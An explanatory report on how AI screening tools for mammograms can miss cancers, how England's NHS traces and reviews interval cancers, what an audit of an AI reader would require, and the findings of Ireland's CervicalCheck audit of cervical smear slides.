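# Finding the cancers and other disease that AI screening tools miss after deployment

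## How AI reads screening images and why some misses take years to appear

Population screening programmes invite people without symptoms for tests at fixed intervals, to find disease early. Breast cancer, cervical cancer and eye damage from diabetes are common targets, and the test for each produces an image that a person or software must read. An AI reader is software that scores these images and so influences whether the health service calls the person back. Programmes in several countries now use AI readers routinely.

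Every reader makes mistakes. A false alarm comes to light within weeks, when further tests find nothing, but a miss usually stays hidden until the person falls ill or has a later screen, because she has been told her result is normal and she feels well. A silent miss is disease that was present at screening but got a normal result, with no sign of the error at the time. Breast screening in England is a good example of how this happens, partly because the National Health Service (NHS) has for decades collected data on the cancers its readers did not find.

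### A screening round

England invites women for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every three years from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), the programme's specification, sets out the steps. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast. Two readers then judge the images, a practice called double reading that is compulsory in the NHS. Some services hide the first reader's opinion from the second. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates.

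Arbitration gives limited protection against missed cancers because services use it mostly on images that at least one reader has flagged. An arbitrator can prevent unnecessary recalls, but the programme's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) states that an arbitrator cannot add to the number of cancers the readers detect. An image that both readers pass normally goes no further.

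The woman then gets a letter. If her result is normal, it should arrive within two weeks. Otherwise, the service offers her an assessment appointment within three weeks of the screen. At the appointment, staff examine her, take more images and, if necessary, take a needle sample. About 96 in 100 women need no further tests, according to *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), the leaflet for women deciding whether to attend. The other figures in this table come from the programme's guidance on cancers that appear between screens, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024).

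| Term | Meaning | For 1,000 women screened in England |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two readers judge each image; a further reader or panel settles disagreements | 2,000 readings, plus arbitration |
| Recall rate | Share of women whom the service calls back for further tests | About 40 women, or 4% |
| Detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | About 9 |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screen | About 3 |
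| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test picks up | 9 out of 12, or 75% |
| Threshold | AI score above which the software flags an image | At a 4% setting, about 40 images flagged |

Most of those three interval cancers are not the result of a reader's mistake. When reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram, they find nothing visible in about 80% of cases and very subtle changes in another 13%. Only about 7% are false negatives, meaning cancers that most readers would have spotted. That is 0.2 per 1,000 women, or one woman in roughly 4,800. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that 2.15 million women were screened in 2024/25, which would imply about 450 false negatives from that year's screening.

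The 75% in the table is somewhat suspect because it counts as misses many cancers that no one could have seen, and leaves out cancers that caused no symptoms before the next screen found them. The same software can score very differently depending on which cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on old screens from 115,973 women at five UK services and followed the women's records for 39 months. Its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader, when they counted every cancer that surfaced, including those found in the next round of screening. It was 91% when they counted only cancers that the original screen had caught. Anyone comparing two AI products, or a product with a radiologist, should first check which cancers each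 figure counts.

### Scores and thresholds

An AI reader's direct output is a number, not a verdict. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) tested a fairly typical commercial product, Transpara, in southern Sweden. The software first evens out differences in brightness between makes of X-ray machine. Two neural networks then search the image, one for calcifications (small specks of calcium that can accompany a tumour) and one for lumps in soft tissue. The software gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100 and marks those that score above a threshold set by the user. Finally, it gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of screening mammograms receive each score.

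Someone then has to choose the score at which women are recalled. A threshold of 9.01 would recall about 10% of those screened, 9.67 would recall 4%, and 9.92 would recall 1%. Lång and colleagues applied all three to the earlier mammograms, read as normal at the time, of 429 women who later had interval cancers. At 9.01, the software flagged the examination and marked the right spot in 83 cases where reviewers could also see something in retrospect. At 9.92, with a tenth as many recalls, it did so in 20.

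So whether an AI reader misses a cancer depends on the threshold. A service that flags the top 10% of images would catch a cancer that scores 9.5, while one that flags the top 4% would miss it without any alert, even though the software gave it the same score.

### Three jobs, and who is left to notice

How much an AI miss matters depends on how many people look at the image anyway. AI is usually used as an aid to human readers, as an independent second reader, or for triage.

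When used as an aid, the software displays its marks on the screen while the radiologists read the image. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, calls this a concurrent overlay. If the AI misses a cancer, it leaves that area unmarked, but both radiologists still look at the whole image and either can flag the cancer, unless the lack of marks has reassured them.

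*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) offers some evidence of how well people catch cancers that AI misses. A human read every case after an AI first reader. The human missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of those. In the other 13, the AI had flagged the cancer and the human dismissed it. These were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The set contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so the rates do not apply there. The overlap is worrying because a second reader helps only to the extent that it catches cancers the first one misses.

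When AI is used as an independent second reader, it replaces one of the two people who read each image. In the workflows that *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) compared, a second human looks only if the first human and the AI disagree. If the AI misses a cancer and the first reader also passes the image, nobody else sees it. Kelly and colleagues simulated this kind of replacement on their UK data. The human-plus-AI pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found. This is a clear net gain, and a programme would be right to want it. But the 40 are different women from the 231, and in live use nobody would know who they were, because the second human reading that found their cancers would not have taken place.

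A more cautious variant adds the software after two human readers instead of replacing one of them. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers reviewed a case again whenever the AI flagged it after the humans had decided not to recall. If the AI misses a cancer, the woman is no worse off than she would have been with two human readers alone. But many programmes buy the software to save reading time, and this approach saves none.

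Triage means using the AI score to decide how many people, if any, read an image. If the software gives a cancer a low score, it can be caught at that screening only if at least one person still reads the image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal, based on a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, to send only high-scoring scans to a radiologist. On past data, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same share were missed in England, where screening finds 9 cancers per 1,000, that would be about 0.24 per 1,000, slightly more than the whole current rate of false negatives. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian examinations used a three-dimensional form of mammography and the calculation ignores extra cancers that the software might find.

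### Why a false alarm surfaces and a miss does not

Women who are recalled have further tests within weeks, so the service learns whether nearly all of its recalls were right. The other 96% have no further tests after a normal result, which leaves the service unable to tell whether those results were correct. This is hard to avoid, because screening works by sparing most people the extra tests.

A service with a new AI reader can therefore see its false alarms almost at once but can hardly see its misses. Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently at London screening sites and reviewed the threshold with about two weeks of data, when the recall rate was the main figure available. The detection rate is also available quickly, but it is imprecise. A service that screens 20,000 women a year expects about 180 cancers, and chance alone will often move that number by a dozen in either direction.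 Four extra misses would be enough to double the false negatives, but the service could not distinguish them from chance variation in the detection rate.

### The chain of delay

Suppose that in January 2027 both the first reader and the AI miss a visible cancer on a woman's mammogram. She gets a letter that month saying her result is normal. Unless she develops symptoms, nothing more happens until her next invitation, due in January 2030.

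That could take years. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* (2024) allow services up to 0.65 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third, so the programme expects most of them to appear after the first year. Suppose she finds a lump in early 2029 and a hospital diagnoses cancer in March. If the hospital's breast team asks about her screening history, the screening service may learn of the cancer within weeks and can retrieve her old images for review. Otherwise, it has to learn of the case through the cancer registry.

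Registries are slow mainly because they check their data. NATCAN, the centre that runs England's national cancer audits, says full registration data on a year's diagnoses usually takes 18 to 24 months to arrive; it received the 2022 data in December 2024. A quicker but less accurate dataset is ready four to five months after diagnosis. The woman's full record would therefore appear in the second half of 2031. Only then can registry linkage, the matching of screening records to registered cancers, reliably pick up the cases that no one reported locally. The last step is to review the 2027 images to establish whether the cancer was visible at all.

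Assessing the AI reader's whole record takes longer than learning the outcome for one woman. Women screened in December 2027 can have interval cancers until December 2030, and full registration data on those cancers would arrive in the second half of 2032. The quick dataset would bring that forward to spring 2031. A single service may need to pool several years of data, since the standards treat interval cancer figures at that level as meaningful only with at least three years.

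If the missed cancer causes no symptoms before January 2030, the next screen finds it and the service records a success. In Kelly and colleagues' data, 336 women had interval cancers and 789 had cancers that the following round detected. Google's software had flagged about a quarter of each group at the original screen, although in nearly half of those cases it did not mark the exact lesion. Many of the remaining cancers were presumably too small to see at the time or had not yet started. Still, counting only interval cancers will understate how many cancers a reader missed.

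### One version, many sites

Human readers miss cancers for reasons such as dense tissue, a subtle growth pattern or a lapse of attention. Some also have blind spots, but the second reader probably does not share them, and they affect only the cases that person reads. NHS readers must report at least 5,000 cases a year. One AI version installed as second reader across England would report about 2.15 million a year, 430 times that minimum, and would make the same mistake on the same kind of image in every clinic.

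The mistakes seem to have a pattern. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study in which a commercial product missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. It was more likely to miss those that were small, low-grade, in dense tissue or in unusual parts of the breast. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers to be actionable, though they had also missed about a third of them. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found a median size of 9 mm for cancers that software missed and 21 mm for those that people missed. The study had only 26 cancers, chosen because human and AI readings conflicted, so the size gap is no more than suggestive.

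Repeated error also makes a bad reader harder to find. Every year the NHS compares each reader's recall and detection figures with those of colleagues to identify outliers. If every site runs the same AI version at the same threshold, there is no separate reader to compare it with, and the sites' results can agree closely even when they all miss the same cancers.

In one respect, though, software is much easier to investigate than a person. A radiologist who looks again at a 2027 mammogram in 2031 knows why they were asked, and reviewers who know that disease followed tend to see signs that an ordinary reader would not. Software should avoid this hindsight bias, because the same version should return the same score for the same image. Lång and colleagues raised the possibility of using AI to classify interval cancers for this reason, cautioning that their own human reviewers had known that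 every case was a cancer. The NHS keeps mammograms for at least eight years, so the images will normally still be available. Once investigators know what kind of cancer a version misses, they can also search the archive for other mammograms with the same appearance.

This depends on someone having kept the old version of the software and the threshold each site used. Manufacturers update their products often, and Transpara already had a newer version by the time Lång and colleagues published. A new version can score an old mammogram, but its score is not evidence of how the old version scored it.

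## How the NHS counts and reviews breast cancers found between screens

The NHS built its system for interval cancers long before AI readers reached its clinics. The system produces a rate, which gives a rough idea of how a service or the whole programme is doing. It also produces a judgement on each woman's earlier mammogram, so that staff can learn from it and she can find out whether anything was visible. The rate and the judgements follow different rules about which women to include.

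### How a case comes to light

The woman in the last section had a normal result in January 2027 and a cancer diagnosis in March 2029. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* (2025), the programme's toolkit for staff, sets out what the hospital clinic that diagnosed her should do. Staff there should ask whether she has been screened in the last three years, give her a leaflet about interval cancers, contact the service that screened her and send it the new images. They should not discuss her old mammogram with her until the screening service has reviewed it.

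Where one hospital runs both the clinic and the screening service, screening staff can also check newly diagnosed patients at the meeting where specialists discuss their treatment. A service that only does screening usually hears of a case from the Screening Quality Assurance Service, which oversees quality in NHS screening. The Quality Assurance Service uses the Screening History Information Management system (SHIM), a national system that links cancer diagnoses to screening histories.

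A national system is necessary partly because women move house. Each screening office runs its own copy of the database, and under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* a woman's history is not transferred when she moves to a new office. If Leeds screened her and Bristol diagnosed her, neither office's database would contain both the screening and the diagnosis unless someone passed the information on. Researchers who tested an AI reader in London also found that local records were incomplete.

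Besides matching, staff have to classify the cancers. *National collation of breast interval cancer data* (Offman and Duffy, 2012) lists five classes for women of screening age: cancers found by screening, interval cancers, and cancers in women who had never attended, had stopped attending or had not been invited. An interval cancer that staff put in the wrong class is not counted as one.

Once a service learns of a case, it must open an "interval episode" on the National Breast Screening System (NBSS), the database that every service uses. It has six months to enter the imaging results, and a second person must check the entries. These steps don't depend on whether a person or an AI read the mammogram, so they would also cover cancers that an AI reader had missed.

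### Which cancers enter the rate

The programme's interval cancer guidance, *Breast screening*, defines the rate as the number of eligible women who develop an invasive interval cancer within 36 months of their last screen, divided by the number of eligible women screened in the year in question. A service that screened 20,000 women and later traced 60 such cancers would have a rate of 3 per 1,000.

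Invasive cancers have spread from the duct or lobule where they began into the surrounding breast. Non-invasive disease, mostly ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), seldom causes symptoms, so a woman diagnosed with it between screens has probably had a mammogram outside the programme, according to *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme in England* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011). Counting these cases would raise the interval cancer rate wherever private screening is popular. In the paper's data, less than 5% of interval cancers were non-invasive, compared with about 21% of the cancers that screening found. Because the rate leaves out non-invasive cases, it gives almost no information about whether a reader, human or AI, is missing DCIS.

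The 36-month limit makes services comparable. Some invitations go out early and many go out late; the standards accept a service that invites 90% of women on time. Without the limit, a service running four months late would count four extra months of interval cancers, and its mammogram readers would look worse because of the delay.

Those late cancers are still worth reviewing, because the old mammogram is just as instructive. The guidance therefore requires a review of every cancer diagnosed within 40 months of screening, at any age and including non-invasive disease. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) explains the extra four months as an allowance for scheduling delays.

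| Diagnosis | In the rate? | Review of the old mammogram? |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer, 26 months after a normal screen | Yes | Yes |
| DCIS, 14 months after | No | Yes |
| Invasive cancer, 38 months after, next invitation running late | No | Yes |
| Invasive cancer at 72, 30 months after her final routine screen | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer found at the next routine screen | No | Only if she had further tests last time |

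The woman of 72 is included because the programme stops inviting women at 71. She has no next screen to end the interval, so it ends at the 36-month limit.

### What the national figures show

Bennett and colleagues published the first national rates of interval cancers. They collected individual records of women aged 50 to 64 screened by the programme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between April 1997 and March 2003. The records covered 7.3 million screens and 21,281 invasive interval cancers.

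| Time since normal screen | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | Range across regions | Expected when the programme set its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.55 | 0.43–0.76 | 0.45 |
| Second year | 1.13 | 0.92–1.47 | 0.65 |
| Third year | 1.22 | 0.93–1.57 | 1.30 |
| All three years | 2.91 | 2.28–3.79 | 2.40 |

The expected rates came from a Swedish screening trial, adjusted for how common breast cancer was in England and Wales. The observed rates were well above the expected rates in the first two years and slightly below them in the third. The excess does not necessarily mean that readers performed poorly, because breast cancer had become about 11% more common since the programme calculated the expected rates, partly due to hormone replacement therapy. Correcting for this increase explains only some of the excess.

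Interval cancer rates should keep rising with time since the last screen, but they barely moved in the third year and dipped in months 33 to 35. Bennett and colleagues suggest that some services were already rescreening women by then, or that women who noticed a symptom waited for their invitation instead of going to a doctor. Either would cause some would-be interval cancers to be counted as screen-detected. Offman and Duffy found that regional differences were 30–50% smaller when they stopped counting at 24 months, which women in every service reach before their next screen. For the same reason, comparisons of sites with and without AI should probably start with the 24-month rate.

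A more serious problem is that regional rates depend on how completely cancers are traced. In 1997/98 they ranged from 1.62 to 3.78 per 1,000. Some regional quality assurance centres did not yet routinely exchange data with their cancer registry, and Bennett and colleagues think the low rates there probably reflected poor tracing. Regions with high rates, such as the West Midlands, tended to have the best registries and the strongest links to them. One region lacked the invasive status of a quarter of its latest cancers, so these were excluded and its rate fell. A low rate is therefore good news only where tracing has been shown to be complete. A service that reports fewer interval cancers after adopting an AI reader should also have to show that its tracing is complete.

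The interval cancer rate can respond to changes in screening. It fell from 2.97 per 1,000 women screened in 2003/04 to 2.67 the year after, and Offman and Duffy attribute the fall to services taking two X-rays of each breast instead of one at repeat screens. Scotland, which had not made the change, would have been a useful comparison, but it could not supply data for the second year. *Interval Cancers and Duty of Candour, a UK Perspective* (Cornford and Sharma, 2019) reports that the rate was back at 2.95 by 2007/08. Either more cancer in the population or better tracing of interval cancers could have cancelled out the gain.

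In 2017 the programme raised the interval cancer rates allowed by its standards to their present level. *Breast Consolidated Standards*, the draft of the new standards, explains that expected rates had risen by 25% as breast cancer became more common. But the allowance for the first two years combined rose by 71%, from 1.20 to 2.05 per 1,000. The new figure is close to the rate Bennett and colleagues had observed (1.68) plus a quarter. If that is how the programme arrived at it, the standard partly reflects past performance, and meeting it shows only that a service is no worse than usual.

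### How complete is the matching?

The Netherlands, which screens women every two years, has relied on linking screening records to cancer registries from early on. For the first national figures, Fracheboud, de Koning and colleagues (1999), in *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme*, compared the date of birth, the first four letters of the surname and the postcode in the two sets of files, then checked the matches by hand. They matched the files region by region, so they could miss women treated in another region. They estimated the resulting shortfall at about 4%.

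A later Dutch study, *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* (Sankatsing, Fracheboud and colleagues, 2018), used an algorithm to match 7.3 million screens from 2004 to 2011 against a national registry. The algorithm could match 94% of all breast cancers automatically and sort them provisionally into screen-detected and interval cancers. Regional screening organisations then checked the unclassified cancers against medical files, so the final count should be more than 94% complete. The interval cancer rate was 2.2 per 1,000 over two years.

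England now has a comparable linked dataset for research. In *Development and quality appraisal of a new English breast screening linked data*, Brettschneider, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used NHS numbers to link the records of 76 of the 79 English screening services to the cancer registry. From 1997, when the NHS number became universal, they found 96.2% of screen-detected cancers in the registry. This measure differs from the Dutch 94% because it starts from cancers the screening service already knew about. The same check isn't possible for interval cancers because there is no independent list of them.

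At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the missing 3.8% is 0.11 per 1,000. That is about half the increase England would see if its false negatives doubled, which would add about 0.2 per 1,000. If matching improved modestly in the year a service started using an AI reader, the change could therefore look like a 50% rise in missed cancers. A modest decline in matching could hide a rise of the same size.

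Linking each woman's records also did not show which screen, if any, had found her cancer. The registry had no reliable marker for cancers found by screening, so Brettschneider and colleagues used dates. They matched a registered cancer to a screening episode that had found cancer if it was diagnosed between 7 days before and 100 days after the screen, and classified all others as not screen-detected. The work was also slow. Ethical approval took 4 months, extraction 9 months, linkage 11 months and permission to release the data another two years, during the pandemic and a reorganisation of the health service. The researchers received the data in 2022, although the records ended in March 2018. Routine monitoring should not need all those steps each time, but a one-off study of an AI reader might.

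### Proportionate incidence

Sankatsing and colleagues studied the switch from film to digital mammography, the closest precedent for introducing AI nationally. Detection rose from 5.1 to 6.3 cancers per 1,000 screens. The interval cancer rate was 2.2 at the start and 2.1 at the end, a difference well within chance. The programme's sensitivity rose from 70% to 74% because screening found more cancers. A new technology can therefore raise sensitivity without reducing the rate of cancers found between screens. An AI reader that found many more slow-growing cancers would have the same effect.

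Sankatsing and colleagues favour a more positive interpretation. Breast cancer was probably becoming more common, so a stable rate of interval cancers would be an improvement. Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing how many cancers the women would have had without screening.

Proportionate incidence builds this in. It is the number of interval cancers in a given year after a normal screen, divided by the number that would have appeared in that year if nobody had been screened:

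proportionate incidence = interval cancer rate ÷ expected rate without screening

Fracheboud and colleagues took their expected rate, 2.32 cancers per 1,000 women a year, from Dutch women aged 50 to 69 in 1989, before national screening. They left out two regions where pilot programmes had already affected the figures. In the first year after a woman's first screen, the interval rate was 0.62 per 1,000, or 27% of the expected rate. In the second year it was 1.21, or 52%. Screening had therefore already picked up about 73% of the cancers due in the first year and 48% of those due in the second. After later screens, the interval rates were almost the same share of the expected rate, at 26% and 55%.

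Proportionate incidence is a fairer measure than a raw rate when populations differ. If two services each have 0.6 interval cancers per 1,000 in the first year, but the first would expect 2 cancers per 1,000 without screening and the second would expect 3, their proportionate incidences are 30% and 20%, so the second service is doing better. Among women aged 50 to 64 having their first screen, Fracheboud and colleagues found that first-year proportionate incidence was about the same in the Netherlands as in two English regions. In the second year, it was 55% in the Netherlands and 48% in North West England.

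The denominator of proportionate incidence, the rate of cancer expected without screening, is an estimate that becomes less reliable over time. England has been screening since 1988, so there is no longer a comparable unscreened group from which to measure it. Women who never attend are a poor substitute because they may differ in their risk. Offman and Duffy give the expected rate as around 2 to 3 per 1,000 a year. With the first-year interval cancer rate of 0.55 per 1,000 from 1997 to 2003, that gives a proportionate incidence of 18% to 28%, a range too wide for judging a single AI product. The uncertainty would matter less in a comparison of two groups from the same area and years, one whose mammograms were read with AI and one without, because any error in the denominator would affect both about equally.

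### Reviewing the old mammogram

To find out which interval cancers a reader should have caught, the service looks again at the earlier images.

At least two reviewers examine each case independently. They start with the screening mammogram and any older images the original readers had, without seeing the mammogram that showed the cancer. They note any abnormal sign and how suspicious it looks, then open the diagnostic images to check whether the sign was in the same place as the cancer. If they saw the diagnostic images first, they would know where to look, and almost any faint shadow there could seem meaningful. This order reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it, because the reviewers still know that the woman had cancer.

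The service then puts the case into one of four categories.

| Category | What reviewers find | Approximate share | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Normal or benign appearance | 80% | The woman can have the result if she wishes |
| Satisfactory with learning points | Signs visible with hindsight, hard to perceive, not obviously malignant | 13% | The same; the case may go into training |
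| Unsatisfactory | Obviously malignant; every reviewer would recall | 7% | Duty of candour applies |
| Unclassifiable | No diagnostic images, or the last screen led to further tests on the same breast | Outside the split | Where there were further tests, a separate review of them |

Nearly all the consequences depend on whether a case falls in the 13% or the 7%. Suppose the woman's 2027 mammogram shows a 9 mm density with a slightly ragged edge. One reviewer calls it obviously malignant. The other noticed it too but would have attributed it to overlapping tissue. The diagnostic images confirm that it was the cancer. The case is classed as "satisfactory with learning points", because the guidance reserves "unsatisfactory" for cases where all reviewers agree. If the second reviewer had agreed with the first, the same image would have counted as a false negative and the woman would have had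 a legal right to an explanation.

Adding reviewers can therefore only reduce the number of unsatisfactory cases. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of calling a particular cancer obvious, and they judge independently, two reviewers will both call it obvious 81% of the time, and three will all do so 73% of the time. Real reviewers tend to find the same cases difficult, so the effect is smaller. But a service that uses three reviewers should still report somewhat fewer false negatives than one that uses two.

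In 2017 the wording for the lowest category changed from "suspicious of malignancy" to "obviously malignant". Cornford and Sharma predicted that this would shrink the category and make it hard to tell whether readers had really improved. They quote a split of 77%, 16% and 7% from before the change, and the guidance still gives 7% for the lowest category. NBSS also still has the old labels, so staff enter an unsatisfactory case as "suspicious". An analyst who pools data from before and after 2017 could easily mistake the old category for the new one.

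Local results suggest that the unsatisfactory category may have shrunk. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues studied 55,010 women screened in Cambridge between 2017 and 2020. Of the roughly 225 invasive interval cancers that reviewers could classify, about 87% were satisfactory and 12% had learning points. Only one was unsatisfactory, compared with about 16 expected at the national rate of 7%. That gap is too big to be chance. Cambridge may have unusually good readers, but its reviewers may also apply the word "obviously" more strictly than others. At a rate of one case in 55,010 women, England would have about 40 false negatives a year, whereas the official share implies about 450.

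Figures from other countries also vary widely. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues cite an earlier review in which studies classed between 13.6% and 35% of interval cancers as missed. They also cite an experiment in which reviewers who had more information classed more cancers as missed. Cornford and Sharma say that reviewers would ideally see the cases mixed with normal mammograms, without knowing which women had cancer, but that few services have time for this.

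The categories raise a further problem with an AI reader, because they measure a miss against what human readers would have done. Suppose a service buys software because it finds subtle cancers that people overlook, and the software misses one. Reviewers will see a faint sign for which not every reader would have recalled the woman, and they will class the case as satisfactory. That is fair to a human reader. But if a new version of the software stopped finding subtle cancers, the service would lose much of what it paid for, and the number of unsatisfactory cases might not change.

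The "unclassifiable" category can also hide useful cases. If the AI flagged a woman in 2027, the service recalled her, and the clinic wrongly cleared her, a later cancer on the same side counts as unclassifiable because the readers had spotted something. Two senior clinicians who took no part in the earlier tests then review those tests. This process makes sense for finding out what went wrong at the clinic, but an audit of the software should count the case in the software's favour.

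### Telling the woman

In England, NHS bodies have had a legal duty of candour since November 2014, and other providers since April 2015. They must tell a patient when a "notifiable safety incident" has happened, and apologise. The law defines such an incident as an unintended or unexpected one in her care that could lead, or appears to have led, to death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm.

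When the duty of candour came in, some hospitals took every interval cancer to be notifiable, and Cornford and Sharma describe fears for morale and recruitment in the programme. Under *Duty of candour* (2020), the guidance for all NHS screening programmes, a missed cancer is not "unexpected" if the programme is working within its standards, because some people with a disease will always get a normal result and invitees should know this beforehand. The duty applies only if a review finds that staff did not follow the process, or that someone's reading fell below the standard most staff could achieve, and that the failure contributed to moderate or severe harm.

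In breast screening, whether the duty applies depends mostly on the image category. An unsatisfactory result triggers it, as does an unsatisfactory review of earlier clinic tests. In other cases the woman can still ask for the findings, and the service should give them to her within four months of learning about the cancer. The flowchart in *Breast screening* has a gap. If the diagnostic mammograms are not available, staff discuss this with the patient and record the cancer as unclassifiable, and the process ends.

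Even when the duty applies, the first letter does not include the review's findings. It explains that screening is not 100% accurate and that the service has a review process, and it offers the woman a meeting or a written account. If she wants to know the findings, a clinician who was not involved in her screening meets her with a specialist nurse. Some women will not want this conversation during cancer treatment, and they can change their minds later. However, a woman can decline the offer without realising that hers is one of the rare cases in which the reviewers found a clear mistake.

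The service also reports each unsatisfactory case to the quality assurance service, but under the guidance such a case will not normally count as a screening incident or lead to further investigation. This is sensible for human readers, who all miss an obvious cancer occasionally, but it suits AI readers poorly, because a single obvious miss may be the first example of an error that the same version is making at other sites. To catch patterns, the service's director looks for trends in an annual learning review, but a service that screens 20,000 women a year has only about 60 interval cancers to review, of which perhaps four are unsatisfactory.

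The duty of candour could also go unapplied when it should apply. If an installer set the AI threshold too high, the software could pass dozens of subtle cancers that it would otherwise have flagged. Reviewers looking at the images would class most of them as satisfactory with learning points. The wrong setting could well count as a failure of process, which would trigger the duty if the women had come to harm, but no one would discover the error without knowing what the threshold was.

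### What an AI audit would need

The current guidance, updated on 11 November 2024, does not mention AI. A service that follows it will have the date of the screen, the date of the cancer and the review category. NBSS also holds the original readers' decisions. Brettschneider and colleagues found the first reader's decision missing for only 0.02% of 38 million screens.

| Item | Why an audit of an AI reader needs it |
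|---|---|
| Whether AI was used, and whether as an aid, a second reader or for triage | To compare women whose mammograms AI read with women whose mammograms it did not |
| Product, version and threshold on the day | To group misses by the software that made them |
| The score and any regions marked | To separate cancers that the software passed from those that it flagged and a person dismissed |
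| Make, model and software of the X-ray machine | To find out whether misses cluster on certain equipment |
| Size, grade and type of the cancer | To find out what kind of cancer the software misses |

A service trying out AI may well store some of these elsewhere, but the interval cancer process doesn't require it to bring them together. Pooling them across services would also be difficult. Brettschneider and colleagues could not link the records of a human reader who worked at several centres, and an AI version with a different local code at each site could look like dozens of separate readers.

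The pathology form, the last item in the table, used to be compulsory. The latest revision made it optional because the data may be available from other sources. The registry is one such source, but its coverage is patchy. Brettschneider and colleagues lacked the grade for about 4% of invasive cancers found by screening since 1997, and the oestrogen receptor status, which affects treatment, for 53%. Older records probably account for much of this. Under the guidance, services that want pathology data should preferably collect them as cases arise, because they are harder to recover later. Early collection matters even more for an AI score or threshold, which no pathology department or cancer registry will have kept.

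## What the cervical screening inquiries in Ireland and Northern Ireland found

The NHS arrangements for breast screening work only if the service learns of the cancers, reviews the old images by an agreed method and is ready to tell the women what it finds. Ireland's cervical screening programme audited old tests for years without proper arrangements for any of these steps, and in 2018 the audit became a national scandal. In Northern Ireland, officials could not agree on how to measure the accuracy of the people reading the tests. Laboratory staff read these tests under microscopes, but anyone auditing an AI reader would face most of the same problems.

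A smear test collects cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, and a screener in a laboratory searches thousands of them on a slide for abnormal ones. Lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer. It first causes precancerous changes, which typically take at least ten years to become invasive. Screeners grade these changes as low or high, and women with a high-grade result go for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix at a clinic. *Interval Cancer Report CervicalCheck* (2020), by an expert group for the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, estimates that about 20 in every 1,000 women screened have abnormal cells and that a smear finds only 15 of them.

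### How CervicalCheck audited its slides

CervicalCheck, the Irish programme, began in September 2008. Its staff started logging cervical cancers for audit in 2011 and sent the first case back to a laboratory in October 2012. They wanted the laboratories to learn from their mistakes, and the audit protocol did not provide for telling the women. Scally (2018), in *Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme*, reconstructed the process after the government asked him to investigate. He found seven versions of the protocol, and only the fifth, from 2016, stated an aim for the audit.

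By March 2015 CervicalCheck knew of 1,067 cancers. Three members of staff decided that 300 of them needed review, and 234 of those reviews involved slides. A slide could go through up to three readings:

1. The laboratory that had first read the slide read it again. If its staff now saw a high-grade abnormality, the review ended there.
2. If they stood by their first result, an outside laboratory read the slide.
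3. If the outside laboratory saw a high-grade abnormality and the first had not, a second outside laboratory had the final say.

These rules made it fairly easy to record a miss. If a slide is so ambiguous that each laboratory has an even chance of calling it high-grade, the original laboratory will do so half the time. When it doesn't, both outside laboratories will do so a quarter of the time, so the slide counts as a miss in 62.5% of cases. Under the English breast screening rule that all reviewers must agree, two reviewers would count it as a miss 25% of the time. CervicalCheck's early and late results are also not comparable, because it changed its rules in 2013. Before then, it accepted a change to low grade at once and sent high-grade changes out for checking. Afterwards, it did the reverse.

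The laboratories had little instruction on how to re-read a slide. At Quest Diagnostics, an American company, two senior staff tried to keep to normal screening times. The Coombe hospital in Dublin mixed old slides into routine work where it could, but also went over them with a "fine tooth comb". CPL, in Texas, did no reviews of its own. Scally could find outcomes for only 190 of the 234 cases. In 120 of them, the new reading would have led to a colposcopy. CervicalCheck counted this as having affected the woman's care only if the test was done more than 18 months before the diagnosis, which left 62 cases. Scally thought the cut-off was plainly flawed, because a cancer can advance a good deal in 18 months.

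The audit did pick up a possible pattern. In July 2015 CervicalCheck wrote to Quest that reviewers were commonly upgrading its slides to high grade, and that outside reviewers sometimes saw high-grade cells where Quest had twice seen nothing. Quest's first reply did not address this robustly, so CervicalCheck wrote again in February 2016. Quest answered in detail in July 2016, defending its quality figures and suggesting that the reviewers had been influenced by knowing the women had cancer. This was a reasonable point, but nobody tested it. In September 2017 pathologists from the laboratories and the outside reviewers met and looked at 24 cases together. They disagreed with the audit's final reading in 11 cases and could not reach a consensus on another, so they agreed with it in only half.

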